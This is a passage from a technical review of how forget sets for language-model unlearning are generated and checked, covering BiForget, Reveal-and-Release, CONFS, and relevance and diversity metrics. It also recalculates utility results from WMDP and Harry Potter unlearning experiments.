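With a threshold of 0.3, the text in the bottom row fails on the geometric mean but passes on the plain average. Some programs reverse the sign of the logarithm to avoid negative numbers. Both texts would then pass, but the filter would select unlikely text instead of likely text. Anyone reusing the threshold should check the scale in the code.

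The filter also scores the question along with the answer. One published cybersecurity item describes a fraudulent email at length and has the single-word answer "Phishing". Most of its tokens are in the question, so the score depends mainly on how predictable the question's wording is. Scoring only the answer, given the question, would better test whether the model has learned the fact.

### Whether likelihood can separate memory from fluency

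A model usually chooses likely words, so its own text tends to score well whether or not it repeats training data. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, measured this with GPT-Neo, an open model with public training data. When they scored texts with Min-k%, a random Wikipedia text from the training data ranked above a random unseen text 65% of the time, where 50% is chance.

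They then replaced the unseen text with passages that GPT-Neo generated from the first 30 tokens of each unseen article. The figure fell to 8%, meaning that the generated text looked more like training data than the real training data did in 92% of comparisons. Using a second model as a baseline did not help, since the figure for that method fell from 61% to 6%.

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) gave a theoretical reason for this confusion in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*. They proved that the same measure is asymptotically optimal for identifying training data and for identifying machine-written text. A high score on text generated by the target model is therefore weak evidence that the text came from its training data.

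Likelihood can still be useful for comparing a model's outputs with each other. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) combined likelihood with zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text is easy both to predict and to compress, so comparing the two measures helps correct for repetition. The combined score separated memorised training text from other generated text with high precision. Naseh and Mireshghallah also found that the figure for a zlib-based score rose from 62% to 69% when GPT-Neo wrote the unseen text.

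The zlib score would be a reasonable replacement for BiForget's filter when the model recites passages from the novels. The evidence is weaker for question-answer pairs, which may state a learned fact in new words. The extraction experiments tested for text copied from the model's training data, so a newly written question about Hedwig would not count.

A likelihood filter is also an odd choice for finding implicit knowledge, because it favours the knowledge that is easiest to draw out. "Harry Potter is a wizard" should pass easily, while a fact about a minor character may fail because the character's name is unlikely. The filter may still help remove invented details.

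### The evidence for BiForget's probes

Xu and colleagues tested the second stage by removing parts of it and then unlearning Harry Potter with gradient ascent. They measured privacy leakage, which compares how easily a membership test can identify the forgotten text in the unlearned model and in the retrained reference. A score of 0 matches the reference, and a negative score means traces of the text remain. The target range is −5 to 5.

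| Forget set | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|
| Full BiForget | −15.08 |
| Without role-play | −22.66 |
| Without the likelihood filter's pairs | −21.67 |
| Without either | −24.46 |

Removing both probes made leakage worse by 9.38 points. But the full version was already well outside the target range, and gradient ascent had destroyed the model, leaving it with a general utility of 0.00, compared with 74.5 for the retrained reference. A change in leakage between such models is weak evidence of whether the probes would help a model that still works.

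Leakage scores from ruined models also vary widely. With gradient ascent, Zhu and colleagues' textbook forget set gave a leakage score of 25.42 and a utility of 0.53. The novels gave a leakage score of −24.49, almost the same as BiForget without its probes. The full BiForget set gave less leakage than the novels with gradient ascent and NPO, the two methods that reduced utility to zero, but slightly more with the three methods that preserved some utility.

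Another problem with the ablation is that removing the probes also shrank the forget set. A fair comparison would replace the lost items with the same amount of seed-guided text. Strangely, adding role-play alone improved the score by 2.79 points and the filtered pairs alone by 1.80, but adding both improved it by 9.38. The probes might complement each other, or the extra data might matter more than how the model produced it. Xu and colleagues average over five runs but don't give the spread, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

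### Searching for better instructions

In September 2025, Xie and colleagues published Reveal-and-Release, which replaces hand-written prompts with an automated search over soft prompts. These are lists of numbers that the system adjusts to represent different instructions. A small neural network predicts how well each soft prompt will score. The NeuralUCB algorithm then picks one based on its predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty, so the search also covers prompts unlike those already tried.

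The target model writes responses using the chosen instruction, and the system scores them and updates the network. After a fixed number of trials, the model uses the best instruction to generate a batch of text for the forget set. The next search starts from ten of the best earlier prompts and rewards responses that differ from the text collected so far.

Each score combines relevance and diversity. To remove toxic behaviour, for example, Xie and colleagues measured relevance with a toxicity score. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a collection contains. The system turns $n$ texts into embeddings and builds a matrix $K$ of their similarities, with 1 for identical texts. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

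$$v = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

Ten identical texts score 1, and ten completely unrelated texts score 10. For two texts with a similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, so the score is about 1.65.

A weighted harmonic mean combines the Vendi score $v$ with the relevance score $\tau$:

$$\text{Score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}$$

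where $\alpha$ sets the weight on diversity. If both scores ran from 0 to 1 and had equal weight, a relevance of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.1 would give 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. A harmonic mean makes it hard for a very high score on one measure to compensate for a very low score on the other.

However, toxicity can't exceed 1, while the Vendi score can be as high as the number of texts. If the two are weighted equally, a toxicity of 0.8 and a Vendi score of 50 give a combined score of 1.57. Doubling the Vendi score raises this only to 1.59, but increasing toxicity to 0.9 instead raises it to 1.77. The published algorithm doesn't rescale the Vendi score, so diversity may have had little influence once the collection became large.

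The winning instructions fit this explanation. All three contain the phrase "a response that is toxic and insulting" and differ mainly in the words around it. The search produced instructions close to what a person would have written on the first attempt. Much of the variety in the 89,497 generated texts probably came from the many different openings the model had to continue.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The toxicity score is the highest toxicity among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

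| Data for unlearning | Toxicity, hard prompts | Toxicity, ordinary prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.731 | 0.299 | 7.21 |
| External | 0.448 | 0.187 | 10.41 |
| Self-generated | 0.305 | 0.184 | 7.55 |

On hard prompts, the share of outputs with toxicity above 0.5 fell from 36.5% to 4.8% with self-generated data. On ordinary prompts, the two kinds of data worked about equally well.

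A second comparison leaves out the repair step that only the self-generated run had included. Xie and colleagues subtracted the learned weights once for each kind of data, at strengths chosen to give similar toxicity. Perplexity was 10.40 with external data and 7.81 with text the model generated from the same openings. It was 9.62 with openings from another dataset, so the choice of openings mattered too.

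The matching is uncertain because the external-data run has a toxicity of 0.325 in this comparison and 0.448 in the main results, at almost the same perplexity. If the higher figure is correct, the advantage of self-generated data is larger than the comparison suggests.

These experiments are stronger evidence for self-generated data than for the search. Xie and colleagues do not compare their optimised instructions with a plain request. In another task, they made the model worse at recognising people's names in text, using direct prompts and no search. At the same level of forgetting, self-generated data still preserved more of the model's ability to recognise other entities (an average score of 0.280, compared with 0.228 for external data).

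The search would also be harder to use for facts. A toxicity classifier can score any response, but a classifier that checks whether text is about Harry Potter would give the invented scene with the villain a high score. The relevance score would need to depend on some evidence that the model had learned the details.

### Following up on what the model recalls

CONFS, which Kim and colleagues published in September 2026, starts with an open-ended request and follows up on the answers. The example below shows how it could process one fact about Newt Scamander, a textbook author in the Harry Potter novels.

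| Step | Model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Target model | "Newt Scamander wrote the textbook *Fantastic Beasts and Where to Find Them*." |
| Triplet | GPT-4o | (Newt Scamander, textbook, *Fantastic Beasts and Where to Find Them*) |
| Missing attribute | GPT-4o | Publication year |
| Follow-up answer | Target model | 1927 |
| Question-answer pair | GPT-4o | "In what year did Newt Scamander publish *Fantastic Beasts and Where to Find Them*?" – "1927" |
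| Consistency check | Target model and a small classifier | Keep or discard the pair |

The target model is first prompted five times, at a temperature of 0.7, to list everything it can about the person. GPT-4o splits compound claims into smaller ones, turns each claim into a subject-relation-object triplet, and flags objects that have another attribute worth asking about. The target model then outputs that attribute or "UNKNOWN", which ends the follow-up. A successful follow-up also produces a second question, such as "Which textbook did Newt Scamander publish in 1927?"

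Using GPT-4o for a real privacy request would send the person's details to an outside company. Running one of the smaller open models that Kim and colleagues tested would avoid this.

For the consistency check, the target model answers each question five more times. A classifier estimates the probability that each new answer $a_j$ contradicts the original answer $a$, and CONFS averages the results:

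$$h = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(\text{contradiction}\mid a,a_j)$$

CONFS keeps the pair if $h$ is below 0.7. Suppose the classifier gives 0.05 to a repeated "1927" and 0.95 to any other year. If three of the five answers give another year, $h$ is 0.59 and CONFS keeps the pair. If four do, $h$ is 0.77 and CONFS discards it. The check is therefore lenient, and errors that the model repeats can pass it.

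Even a lenient check can filter out implicit knowledge. Suppose the model produces a fact in 20% of its attempts, both in free recall and when answering the question. The fact has a $1-0.8^5 \approx 0.67$ chance of appearing in at least one of the five lists. With the classifier scores above, it then needs at least two matching answers out of five, which has a probability of 0.26. The chance of passing both stages is about 18%. A direct question may raise the recall rate above 20%, but the example shows why a developer might check rare facts with more samples or a higher threshold.

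*Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) expanded a model's answers before CONFS did. It started from one entity, had the model generate relations and values, and repeated the process for the new entities. It also allowed for values that the model didn't know. CONFS adds at most one attribute to each fact, which limits drift but could miss longer chains. From Newt Scamander, it could reach the year of the textbook, but not the owner of a creature described in the book.

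MAGE, Li and colleagues' pipeline, continues for several steps and keeps the original target in every prompt so that the text stays on topic. The target is always the answer to the questions it writes, such as "Which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014?" CONFS instead names the person in the question and asks for the detail. A forget set should probably include both kinds of question, since models often recall a fact in only one direction.

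### Results for CONFS on TOFU

Kim and colleagues tested CONFS on 20 fictitious authors from TOFU. The original fine-tuning data contained 400 facts about them. Simply asking the model to recall everything recovered 17.7% of these facts. CONFS recovered 34.5% before its follow-up questions and 37.5% afterwards, a gain of about 12 facts from 123 extra pairs. The strict matching rule lowers all these figures, but CONFS still missed much of what the model had learned.

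They then used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn the authors. The table gives the probability of the correct answer and the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, averaged over three runs.

| Forget set | Target authors: probability | Target authors: overlap | Retained authors: probability | Retained authors: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.981 |
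| Original TOFU questions | 0.303 | 0.542 | 0.331 | 0.566 |
| Simple recall request | 0.540 | 0.837 | 0.527 | 0.784 |
| RWKU prompts | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| CONFS without follow-ups | 0.409 | 0.483 | 0.517 | 0.562 |
| CONFS without consistency check | 0.364 | 0.448 | 0.589 | 0.728 |
| Full CONFS | 0.372 | 0.374 | 0.621 | 0.847 |

Full CONFS affected answers about the target authors much more than answers about retained authors. After unlearning, the probability of a correct answer was 0.249 higher for retained authors than for targets. The difference was 0.028 with the original questions and slightly negative with the other two methods of generating data. By this measure, those three forget sets did mostly general damage.

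Most of the improvement within CONFS seems to come from the follow-up questions. The difference between retained and target authors was 0.249 with the full method, 0.225 without the consistency check, and 0.108 without follow-ups. The version without follow-ups may also have lacked the check, because the paper uses the same name for an unfiltered set when it compares set sizes. If so, adding follow-ups raised the difference by 0.117, and then adding the check raised it by 0.024.

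That is a large effect for about 12 newly recovered facts. The follow-ups also add more specific questions about facts already in the set, which may help focus the training on the target authors. Kim and colleagues don't test this separately.

The consistency check mainly protected the retained authors. Removing it left the probability for the targets almost unchanged, at 0.364 instead of 0.372, well within the variation between runs. With NPO, the check raised the probability for retained authors from 0.499 to 0.681, but it also raised the probability for the targets from 0.359 to 0.443, so removal was less complete. A developer who cares most about complete removal might therefore keep some of the uncertain pairs and accept more damage to other knowledge.

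## Checking the data before training on it

Some of the text in a generated forget set may be off-topic, repetitive or false, and finding this out takes less compute before unlearning than after. Zhu and colleagues searched over 72 combinations of settings for representation misdirection (RMU), and each new forget set may need a new search. Checking 1,000 texts for relevance takes only one pass through a small encoder.

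A sensible order is to read roughly 100 randomly chosen texts from the set, then measure the set's relevance, diversity and size, and finally test whether the target model has the knowledge the set covers. None of these measures has a fixed passing score, so developers should also score a comparison set, such as the previous version of the forget set.

Xu and colleagues compared BiForget's data with existing forget sets in this way. The official sets are the Harry Potter novels and WMDP's own corpora. The textbook and keyword sets are synthetic and come from Zhu and colleagues, and the filtered sets are existing text selected for "Biology" or "Computer Science". A good set should have a low centroid distance and high cosine similarity and remote-clique scores.

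| Subject | Forget set | Centroid distance (± standard deviation) | Cosine similarity | Remote-clique | Chunks of 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Novels | 36.44 ± 2.27 | 0.58 | 0.5277 | 8,401 |
| Harry Potter | Textbook | 48.11 ± 4.53 | 0.57 | 0.5324 | 20,806 |
| Harry Potter | BiForget | 14.94 ± 2.76 | 0.84 | 0.5824 | 4,122 |
| Biosecurity | Official | 44.40 ± 9.45 | 0.52 | 0.1365 | 24,453 |
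| Biosecurity | Textbook | 29.71 ± 3.82 | 0.69 | 0.1534 | 20,505 |
| Biosecurity | Keyword | 44.07 ± 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.1813 | 20,000 |
| Biosecurity | Filtered | 37.00 ± 8.89 | 0.52 | 0.3366 | 26,105 |
| Biosecurity | BiForget | 19.86 ± 9.36 | 0.77 | 0.3631 | 9,196 |
| Cybersecurity | Official | 9.00 ± 2.34 | 0.80 | 0.1690 | 1,000 |
| Cybersecurity | Textbook | 63.43 ± 5.48 | 0.72 | 0.1611 | 20,893 |
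| Cybersecurity | Keyword | 84.30 ± 10.61 | 0.60 | 0.2024 | 20,000 |
| Cybersecurity | Filtered | 57.07 ± 4.98 | 0.65 | 0.2710 | 92,737 |
| Cybersecurity | BiForget | 49.37 ± 7.67 | 0.76 | 0.3240 | 9,403 |

### Relevance

To calculate the centroid distance, Xu and colleagues sample 1,000 texts and turn them into embeddings. They keep the ones nearest to the embedding of the subject's keyword, such as "Harry Potter", and place them on a two-dimensional map. The score is the distance between the average position (centroid) of these texts and the keyword's position.

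A score based only on the nearest texts leaves out much of the set. The paper's plots show the nearest 200. If the score also uses 200, a set with 200 texts about Harry Potter and 800 about cooking could score as well as one entirely about Harry Potter.

The map comes from t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. For each pair of texts, t-SNE computes a closeness $p_{ij}$ in the original space and $q_{ij}$ on the map, then moves the points to minimise

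$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The value of $p_{ij}$ is large only for close neighbours. For two very different texts it is almost zero, so placing them 80 units apart instead of 50 barely changes the loss. The map therefore shows which texts are similar, but its long distances mean little.

This matters most for cybersecurity, where the official set looks far more relevant than BiForget's, with a distance of 9.00 against 49.37. In the original embedding space, the official set leads only slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 against 0.76. The distances are also unstable. In biosecurity, BiForget's lead over the textbook is 9.85, about one standard deviation of BiForget's own score, and the paper's appendix lists the official cybersecurity set's distance as 11.28 instead of 9.00.

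Xu and colleagues argue that the cosine scores confirm the map, but the two measures agree on which set ranks first in each subject and disagree further down. For example, the filtered cybersecurity text is closer than the textbook on the map but less similar in the original space. Cosine similarity is the better measure to report. The map is more useful for spotting a batch of off-topic text, which may show up as a separate cluster.

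Both measures still depend on the keyword, so text can score well by naming the subject even if it contains no knowledge worth removing. One published sample from the biosecurity textbook recommends "participatory governance models" for biosecurity, and a cybersecurity sample explains that organisations benefit from sharing information about threats. Both use the vocabulary of the subject, but neither contains anything an unlearning request would target. A research paper about one microbe, by contrast, may never use the word "biosecurity". This probably helps explain why the biosecurity textbook has a similarity of 0.69 and WMDP's papers only 0.52, although the papers had the higher unlearning utility in five of Zhu and colleagues' six comparisons.

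For the same reason, "Harry Potter is a famous series about a young wizard" would probably score better than "Draco disarmed Dumbledore", although only the second contains a plot detail. But generic text doesn't always score well. The Harry Potter textbook has the worst scores for its subject, perhaps because its essays on healing spells and Muggles rarely mention Harry.

A list of specific statements is a better reference for checking the data than a keyword. The Knowledge Coverage score compares such a list with the forget set, so it also shows what the set is missing.

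A language model can also judge relevance. Zhu and colleagues sampled 5,000 texts from the textbook and from each comparison set, cut them to 200 words, and asked Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2-VL-72B which text in each pair was more relevant to the subject. Both models preferred the textbook in most comparisons, but in cybersecurity Qwen2 preferred the official set and the keyword set to the textbook, while Llama preferred the textbook to both. The cosine scores for cybersecurity rank the official set above the textbook, as Qwen2 did, and the keyword set below it, as Llama did.

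Pairwise grading shows only which set is better, so the winner may still be poor. Graders see only two texts at a time, so they can't detect repetition across a set, and one with 5,000 copies of a good passage could win every comparison. Cutting texts to 200 words removes differences in length but may also remove a research paper's main findings. Graders may also favour whichever text comes first, so each pair is worth running in both orders.

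For a forget set, a yes-or-no question would be more informative: "Does this passage state a specific fact that someone could learn only from the Harry Potter novels?" The share of passages that get a "yes" is an absolute score, and generic text should get a "no". A person should first label about 100 passages to check whether the grader can be trusted.

### Diversity

Remote-clique is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of texts. *MetaSynth* (2025), which presents a method for generating varied training data, pairs it with the Chamfer distance, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour:

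$$\text{Remote-clique} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} d(x_i,x_j), \qquad \text{Chamfer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{j\neq i} d(x_i,x_j)$$

With cosine distance, remote-clique is $(N-1)/N$ times the score in BiForget's stopping rule, so the two are nearly equal for a large set. Xu and colleagues also used remote-clique to choose the number of seeds and adversarial probes. BiForget's high scores in the table therefore come partly from tuning for this measure.

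The scores are hard to interpret on their own. *DataGen* (2024) reports that remote-clique rose from 0.683 to 0.721 when the sampling temperature went from 0 to 1. BiForget's lead over the novels, 0.055, is slightly larger than that increase of 0.038. But the scale depends on the encoder and the subject, so scores are comparable only when both are the same.

Remote-clique can miss extreme repetition. Suppose a forget set contains 50 copies of a passage about Quidditch and 50 copies of a passage about potions, and the two passages are 0.6 apart. The set's remote-clique score is 0.30. A set of 100 different passages, each 0.3 from every other, scores 0.297. The Chamfer distance distinguishes the two sets because it is 0 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

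Off-topic text also raises the score. Replacing 10 of the 100 different passages with unrelated texts that are 0.9 from everything else raises remote-clique from 0.297 to 0.41. The filtered sets in the table fit this pattern, since they have the second-highest diversity in both security subjects but their cosine similarity is among the lowest. A developer should therefore check diversity only after removing irrelevant text.

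Variety in a forget set may even do harm. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measured how widely a model's activations vary across the questions in a forget set. Across topics, this variance correlated at −0.714 with the model's usefulness after unlearning. The evidence is thin, though, because the data was divided into only seven topics. If each counts as one point, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

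They then removed the 10% of questions that were most unusual. They identified these with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random until each item is isolated, which takes fewer splits for an unusual item. The pruned set scored 0.387 on a measure that combines forgetting with general usefulness over the course of training, compared with 0.343 for the full set and 0.353 for a random subset.

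The facts that Patil and colleagues removed were largely forgotten anyway. Their data was short sentences of the same type, such as ones about where places are, which may have helped forgetting spread. Kim and colleagues found a different result for TOFU, where facts left out of the request were forgotten no faster than facts about unrelated authors. An unusual item in a Harry Potter set could be a misplaced recipe or an obscure plot detail, so someone should read the outliers before deleting them.

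### Size

Xu and colleagues count a smaller forget set as more efficient, and BiForget's Harry Potter set has about half as many chunks as the novels. The official security sets are harder to compare. The Center for AI Safety's online collection, *WMDP Benchmark*, lists about 24,500 rows for the biosecurity corpus and 1,000 for the cybersecurity corpus. These match the "chunk" counts of 24,453 and 1,000 in the table, so the table may be counting whole documents. If so, the official sets are much larger than they appear, because a research paper usually has thousands of tokens.

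A smaller set takes less work to generate and check, but not necessarily less work to train on. Zhu and colleagues run RMU for at most 100 steps with four texts per step, so it uses no more than 400 of the textbook's 20,000 texts. The limits are 1,600 texts for representation rerouting and 6,400 for erasure of language memory. Under RMU, a fact that appears in only one text has at most a 2% chance of being used. Before generating more data, developers should multiply the number of steps by the batch size to find how many texts the run can use.

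Some subjects can be unlearned with surprisingly little text. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with WMDP's biosecurity data. The model's accuracy on the test questions fell from 64.7% to 30.5% with the full set, and to 28.0% with a random 5% of it. Three selection methods more elaborate than random sampling were not clearly better at choosing the 5%.

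Unlearning with the small sets took more passes through the data. With 1% of the texts, RMU took over 70 passes to reach a comparable result, so the model processed about 70% as much text as in one pass through the full set. In some cases, models that had unlearned with less data also recovered the knowledge more easily after further training.

Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 extract the words most relevant to biosecurity from each small set, and training on those words alone produced most of the effect. A large set with few such words may therefore do less than a small one with many, so the texts that contain a seed or another distinctive name are worth counting. But these results concern a broad subject whose texts overlap heavily. For separate facts about a person, the TOFU results suggest including every fact.

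### Agreement with what the model knows

A forget set can be relevant, varied and large but still consist mostly of things the target model never learned. To check for this, Kim and colleagues compared their three TOFU sets with the 400 question-answer pairs used to teach the model. For each pair, an encoder found the three most similar pairs about the same author in the other set. GPT-4o then judged whether any of the three stated the same fact.

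| Forget set | Question-answer pairs | Share outside what the model was taught | Gradient overlap with retained data | Share of taught facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 91% | 0.84 | 17.7% |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 68% | 0.46 | 15.8% |
| CONFS | 300 | 54% | 0.28 | 37.8% |

The RWKU-style set is ten times the size of the free-recall set but recovered slightly fewer facts. This may be because its questions encourage the model to make things up. For example, one published question asks how an author's writing style evolved, whereas a CONFS question about the same author asks for his father's profession.

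Strict matching exaggerates the shares outside the training data. These shares are also slightly inconsistent with the paper's precision scores, which imply 74% for the RWKU-style set and 57% for CONFS.

The gradient overlap shows whether unlearning the untaught facts would interfere with retained knowledge. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradient $g_{N+}$ on the untaught facts and the gradient $g_R$ on the retained data:

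$$\cos(g_{N+},g_R)=\frac{\langle g_{N+},\,g_R\rangle}{\|g_{N+}\|\;\|g_R\|}$$

The cosine runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means more interference. The three sets rank in the same order by cosine as by measured damage.

The overlap is less useful for predicting the size of the damage. Multiplying it by the share of untaught facts gives 0.76 for free recall and 0.15 for CONFS, a ratio of about 5, but the measured increase in loss differed by a factor of 32. The cosine doesn't account for the size of the gradients or how damage builds up over many steps.

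Patil and colleagues found no such relationship. In their experiments, gradient similarity to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of −0.020 with the drop in MMLU scores after unlearning. Their forget sets contained real facts, such as where a university is, while most of the free-recall set was material the model had never been taught. The overlap may therefore help detect sets full of invented facts, but it is a doubtful way to choose between sets of facts the model knows.

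For a real request, the developer has no list of what the model was taught but can use the consistency check from CONFS. It took about 90 seconds per author on one GPU, compared with ten minutes for an unlearning run. To see how often the check passes false answers, the developer could add questions about an invented Hogwarts teacher with made-up answers. If many of these pass, the check is too lenient. The developer can also calculate gradient overlap, using the pairs that fail the check in place of the untaught facts.

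### A checklist of faults

| Fault | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic text | Low cosine similarity to the subject, or a separate cluster on the t-SNE map | Make the seeds more specific and remove the unrelated texts |
| Generic text | High similarity to the keyword, but few passages with a fact specific to the source | Ask for names, events and dates instead of a topic's "significance" |
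| Near-copies | Chamfer distance close to 0, even if remote-clique looks normal | Delete the copies and draw new seeds |
| Missing facts | Statements on an outside checklist with no close match in the set | Generate more text about those items |
| Facts the model never learned | The model's repeated answers disagree with the answer in the set | Remove the pair, or check it again with more samples if it may be a rare fact |
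| More text than training will use | Steps multiplied by batch size is far below the number of texts | Sample evenly across the seeds or train for longer |

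## Unlearning results with synthetic and curated data

Relevance and diversity scores only predict how well a forget set will work; testing it requires unlearning with it. Two papers do this for whole subjects, using both generated and curated text. In August 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that their textbook data worked about as well as WMDP's official forget sets and better than the Harry Potter novels. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that BiForget's data usually worked better still. The papers share a target model, two unlearning methods and several forget sets, so their results can be partly checked against each other, but their accuracy figures for the same data differ by as much as 29 percentage points.

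### Scoring forgetting and damage together

Zhu and colleagues unlearned biosecurity, cybersecurity and Harry Potter separately from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from 2024. They used representation misdirection (RMU), representation rerouting (RR) and erasure of language memory (ELM), with WikiText as the retain set. For the two security subjects they compared the textbook with WMDP's official data, the keyword-generated facts and the filtered papers. For cybersecurity they also included CTFTime, a set of write-ups from security competitions.

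A grid of settings was searched for every combination of model, method and dataset. The RMU grid had 72 settings, covering three weights on the retain loss, three steering strengths, two training lengths and four random seeds, which determine the forget texts used in a run. The ELM grid had 36. Results were averaged over the three settings with the highest unlearning utility.

Unlearning utility is

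$$U = -\tfrac{1}{2}S_f + \tfrac{1}{2}S_r$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the test of target knowledge. $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TriviaQA and MMLU. Take Llama-3 after RR with the biosecurity textbook. Its accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 0.710 to 0.377, so

$$S_f = \frac{0.377-0.710}{0.710} \approx -46.9\%$$

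GSM8K rose by 0.8%, TriviaQA fell by 4.1% and MMLU fell by 8.9%, which average to −4.08%. The utility is therefore

$$U \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(46.9) - \tfrac{1}{2}(4.08) \approx 21.4$$

An untouched model scores 0, but a perfectly unlearned one does not score 100. Since guessing still gives 25% accuracy, a Llama-3 that lost all its biosecurity knowledge and nothing else would score about 32.4. The same figure for Mistral in cybersecurity is only 19.9, because it answered just 41.5% of those questions correctly before unlearning. Utilities for different subjects are therefore not comparable. The score also keeps rising as accuracy falls below the level of guessing. Mistral's best cybersecurity score, 22.13 with the keyword data, is above 19.9 only because its accuracy was 23.0%.

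The equal weights are also debatable, because they can give a higher score to a result that few people who run a model would prefer. With RR on Llama-3, the filtered biosecurity papers scored 22.87 and the textbook 21.39, although the model lost 16.6% of its general ability with the filtered papers and 4.1% with the textbook.

The search chose its settings by their scores on the target test itself. Someone removing a new subject can generate a textbook from a single keyword, but would have to write a test for that subject before tuning the settings this way.

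### Where the textbook matched curated data

The table gives the unlearning utility for the two security subjects.

| Subject | Model and method | Official | Textbook | Filtered | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Mistral, RMU | 24.50 | 22.41 | 20.95 | 13.69 |
| Biosecurity | Mistral, RR | 29.36 | 21.52 | 11.05 | 19.23 |
| Biosecurity | Mistral, ELM | 18.79 | 13.48 | 14.89 | 8.41 |
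| Biosecurity | Llama-3, RMU | 28.35 | 15.54 | 4.92 | −0.02 |
| Biosecurity | Llama-3, RR | 26.34 | 21.39 | 22.87 | 2.83 |
| Biosecurity | Llama-3, ELM | 7.36 | 12.63 | 12.03 | 7.96 |
| Cybersecurity | Mistral, RMU | 19.66 | 19.46 | 10.50 | 22.13 |
| Cybersecurity | Mistral, RR | 1.98 | 20.26 | 17.64 | 18.73 |
| Cybersecurity | Mistral, ELM | 13.87 | 14.67 | 7.20 | 9.12 |
| Cybersecurity | Llama-3, RMU | 18.10 | 17.29 | −6.91 | 4.06 |
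| Cybersecurity | Llama-3, RR | 22.91 | 22.60 | 15.72 | 18.15 |
| Cybersecurity | Llama-3, ELM | 13.49 | 9.79 | 0.53 | 12.53 |

In biosecurity, the official data did better than the textbook in five of the six comparisons, with an average of 22.4 against 17.8. The widest gap was on Llama-3 with RMU, where accuracy fell to 27.8% with the official data but only to 49.2% with the textbook. The utilities printed for RMU in biosecurity do not match the MMLU scores beside them. Recalculating the utilities from those scores almost closes the gap on Mistral, to 25.5 against 25.3, but leaves a gap of about 13 points on Llama-3.

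The official biosecurity data had an advantage because it includes the source papers for the test questions. The official cybersecurity data has no such link to the test, and the textbook did about as well as that data. The textbook's average was higher, at 17.3 against 15.0, but only because the official data cut GSM8K accuracy from 50.2% to 3.7% when used with RR on Mistral. Without that comparison, the official data leads by 17.6 to 16.8. In four of the other five comparisons, the two scores are within a point of each other. In two of them, both datasets scored so close to the maximum possible without pushing accuracy below chance that the test could hardly have distinguished them.

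Human-written text was no guarantee of success. CTFTime averaged only 4.3, and with RMU it reduced Llama-3's GSM8K accuracy from 75.3% to 1.8%.

The textbook outperformed the keyword facts in 10 of 12 comparisons and the filtered papers in 10 of 12. It was also the most consistent, with a lowest score of 9.79, while each of the other sets fell below 2 at least once. This consistency matters to someone who doesn't have the resources to try several forget sets.

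Zhu and colleagues tried a fourth method, Max Entropy, but dropped it because the models lost their fluency. Its results on Mistral show the same split between subjects. The official data scored 15.4 in biosecurity, compared with 6.1 for the textbook, but 2.7 in cybersecurity, compared with 11.0 for the textbook.

### Errors in the Harry Potter table

For Harry Potter, the curated data was excerpts from the novels, and the test used four-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the textbook consistently worked better than the excerpts. Their table contains several errors, so the table below adds utilities recalculated from their published test scores.

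| Model and method | Novels: as printed | Novels: recalculated | Textbook: as printed | Textbook: recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 13.63 | 30.3 | 31.64 | 31.6 |
| Mistral, RR | 31.17 | 32.3 | 32.62 | scores repeat the novels' |
| Mistral, ELM | 7.76 | 7.7 | 22.86 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3, RMU | 8.70 | 8.7 | 31.51 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3, RR | 29.37 | 28.3 | 33.41 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3, ELM | 5.01 | 5.0 | 16.28 | scores repeat the novels' |

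For Mistral with RMU, the printed loss of general ability after unlearning the novels is 37.9%, but the loss calculated from the scores beside it is 3.2%. If the scores are right, the textbook's apparent 18-point advantage shrinks to about one point.

The textbook still does better than the novels in all four rows that can be recalculated for both sets, and by a wide margin in two. With ELM on Mistral, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 36.0% with the textbook but only to 53.9% with the novels. With RMU on Llama-3, the novels did most of their harm outside the unlearning target, cutting GSM8K accuracy from 75.3% to 20.6%.

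The retain set may explain why the novels worked less well as a forget set than a textbook that barely mentions their plot. Novels differ from the Wikipedia articles in the retain set in style as well as subject, so RMU can lower its loss by disrupting the model on stories in general. This could also affect GSM8K problems, which are often short stories about people buying or sharing things. A textbook reads much more like Wikipedia, so the main difference between the forget and retain sets is the subject. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to repeat the run with other novels in the retain set.

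### BiForget on the WMDP questions

Xu and colleagues unlearned the security subjects from Llama-3-8B with RMU, ELM and OBLIVIATE. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Lower is better for the first two tests and higher for the others.

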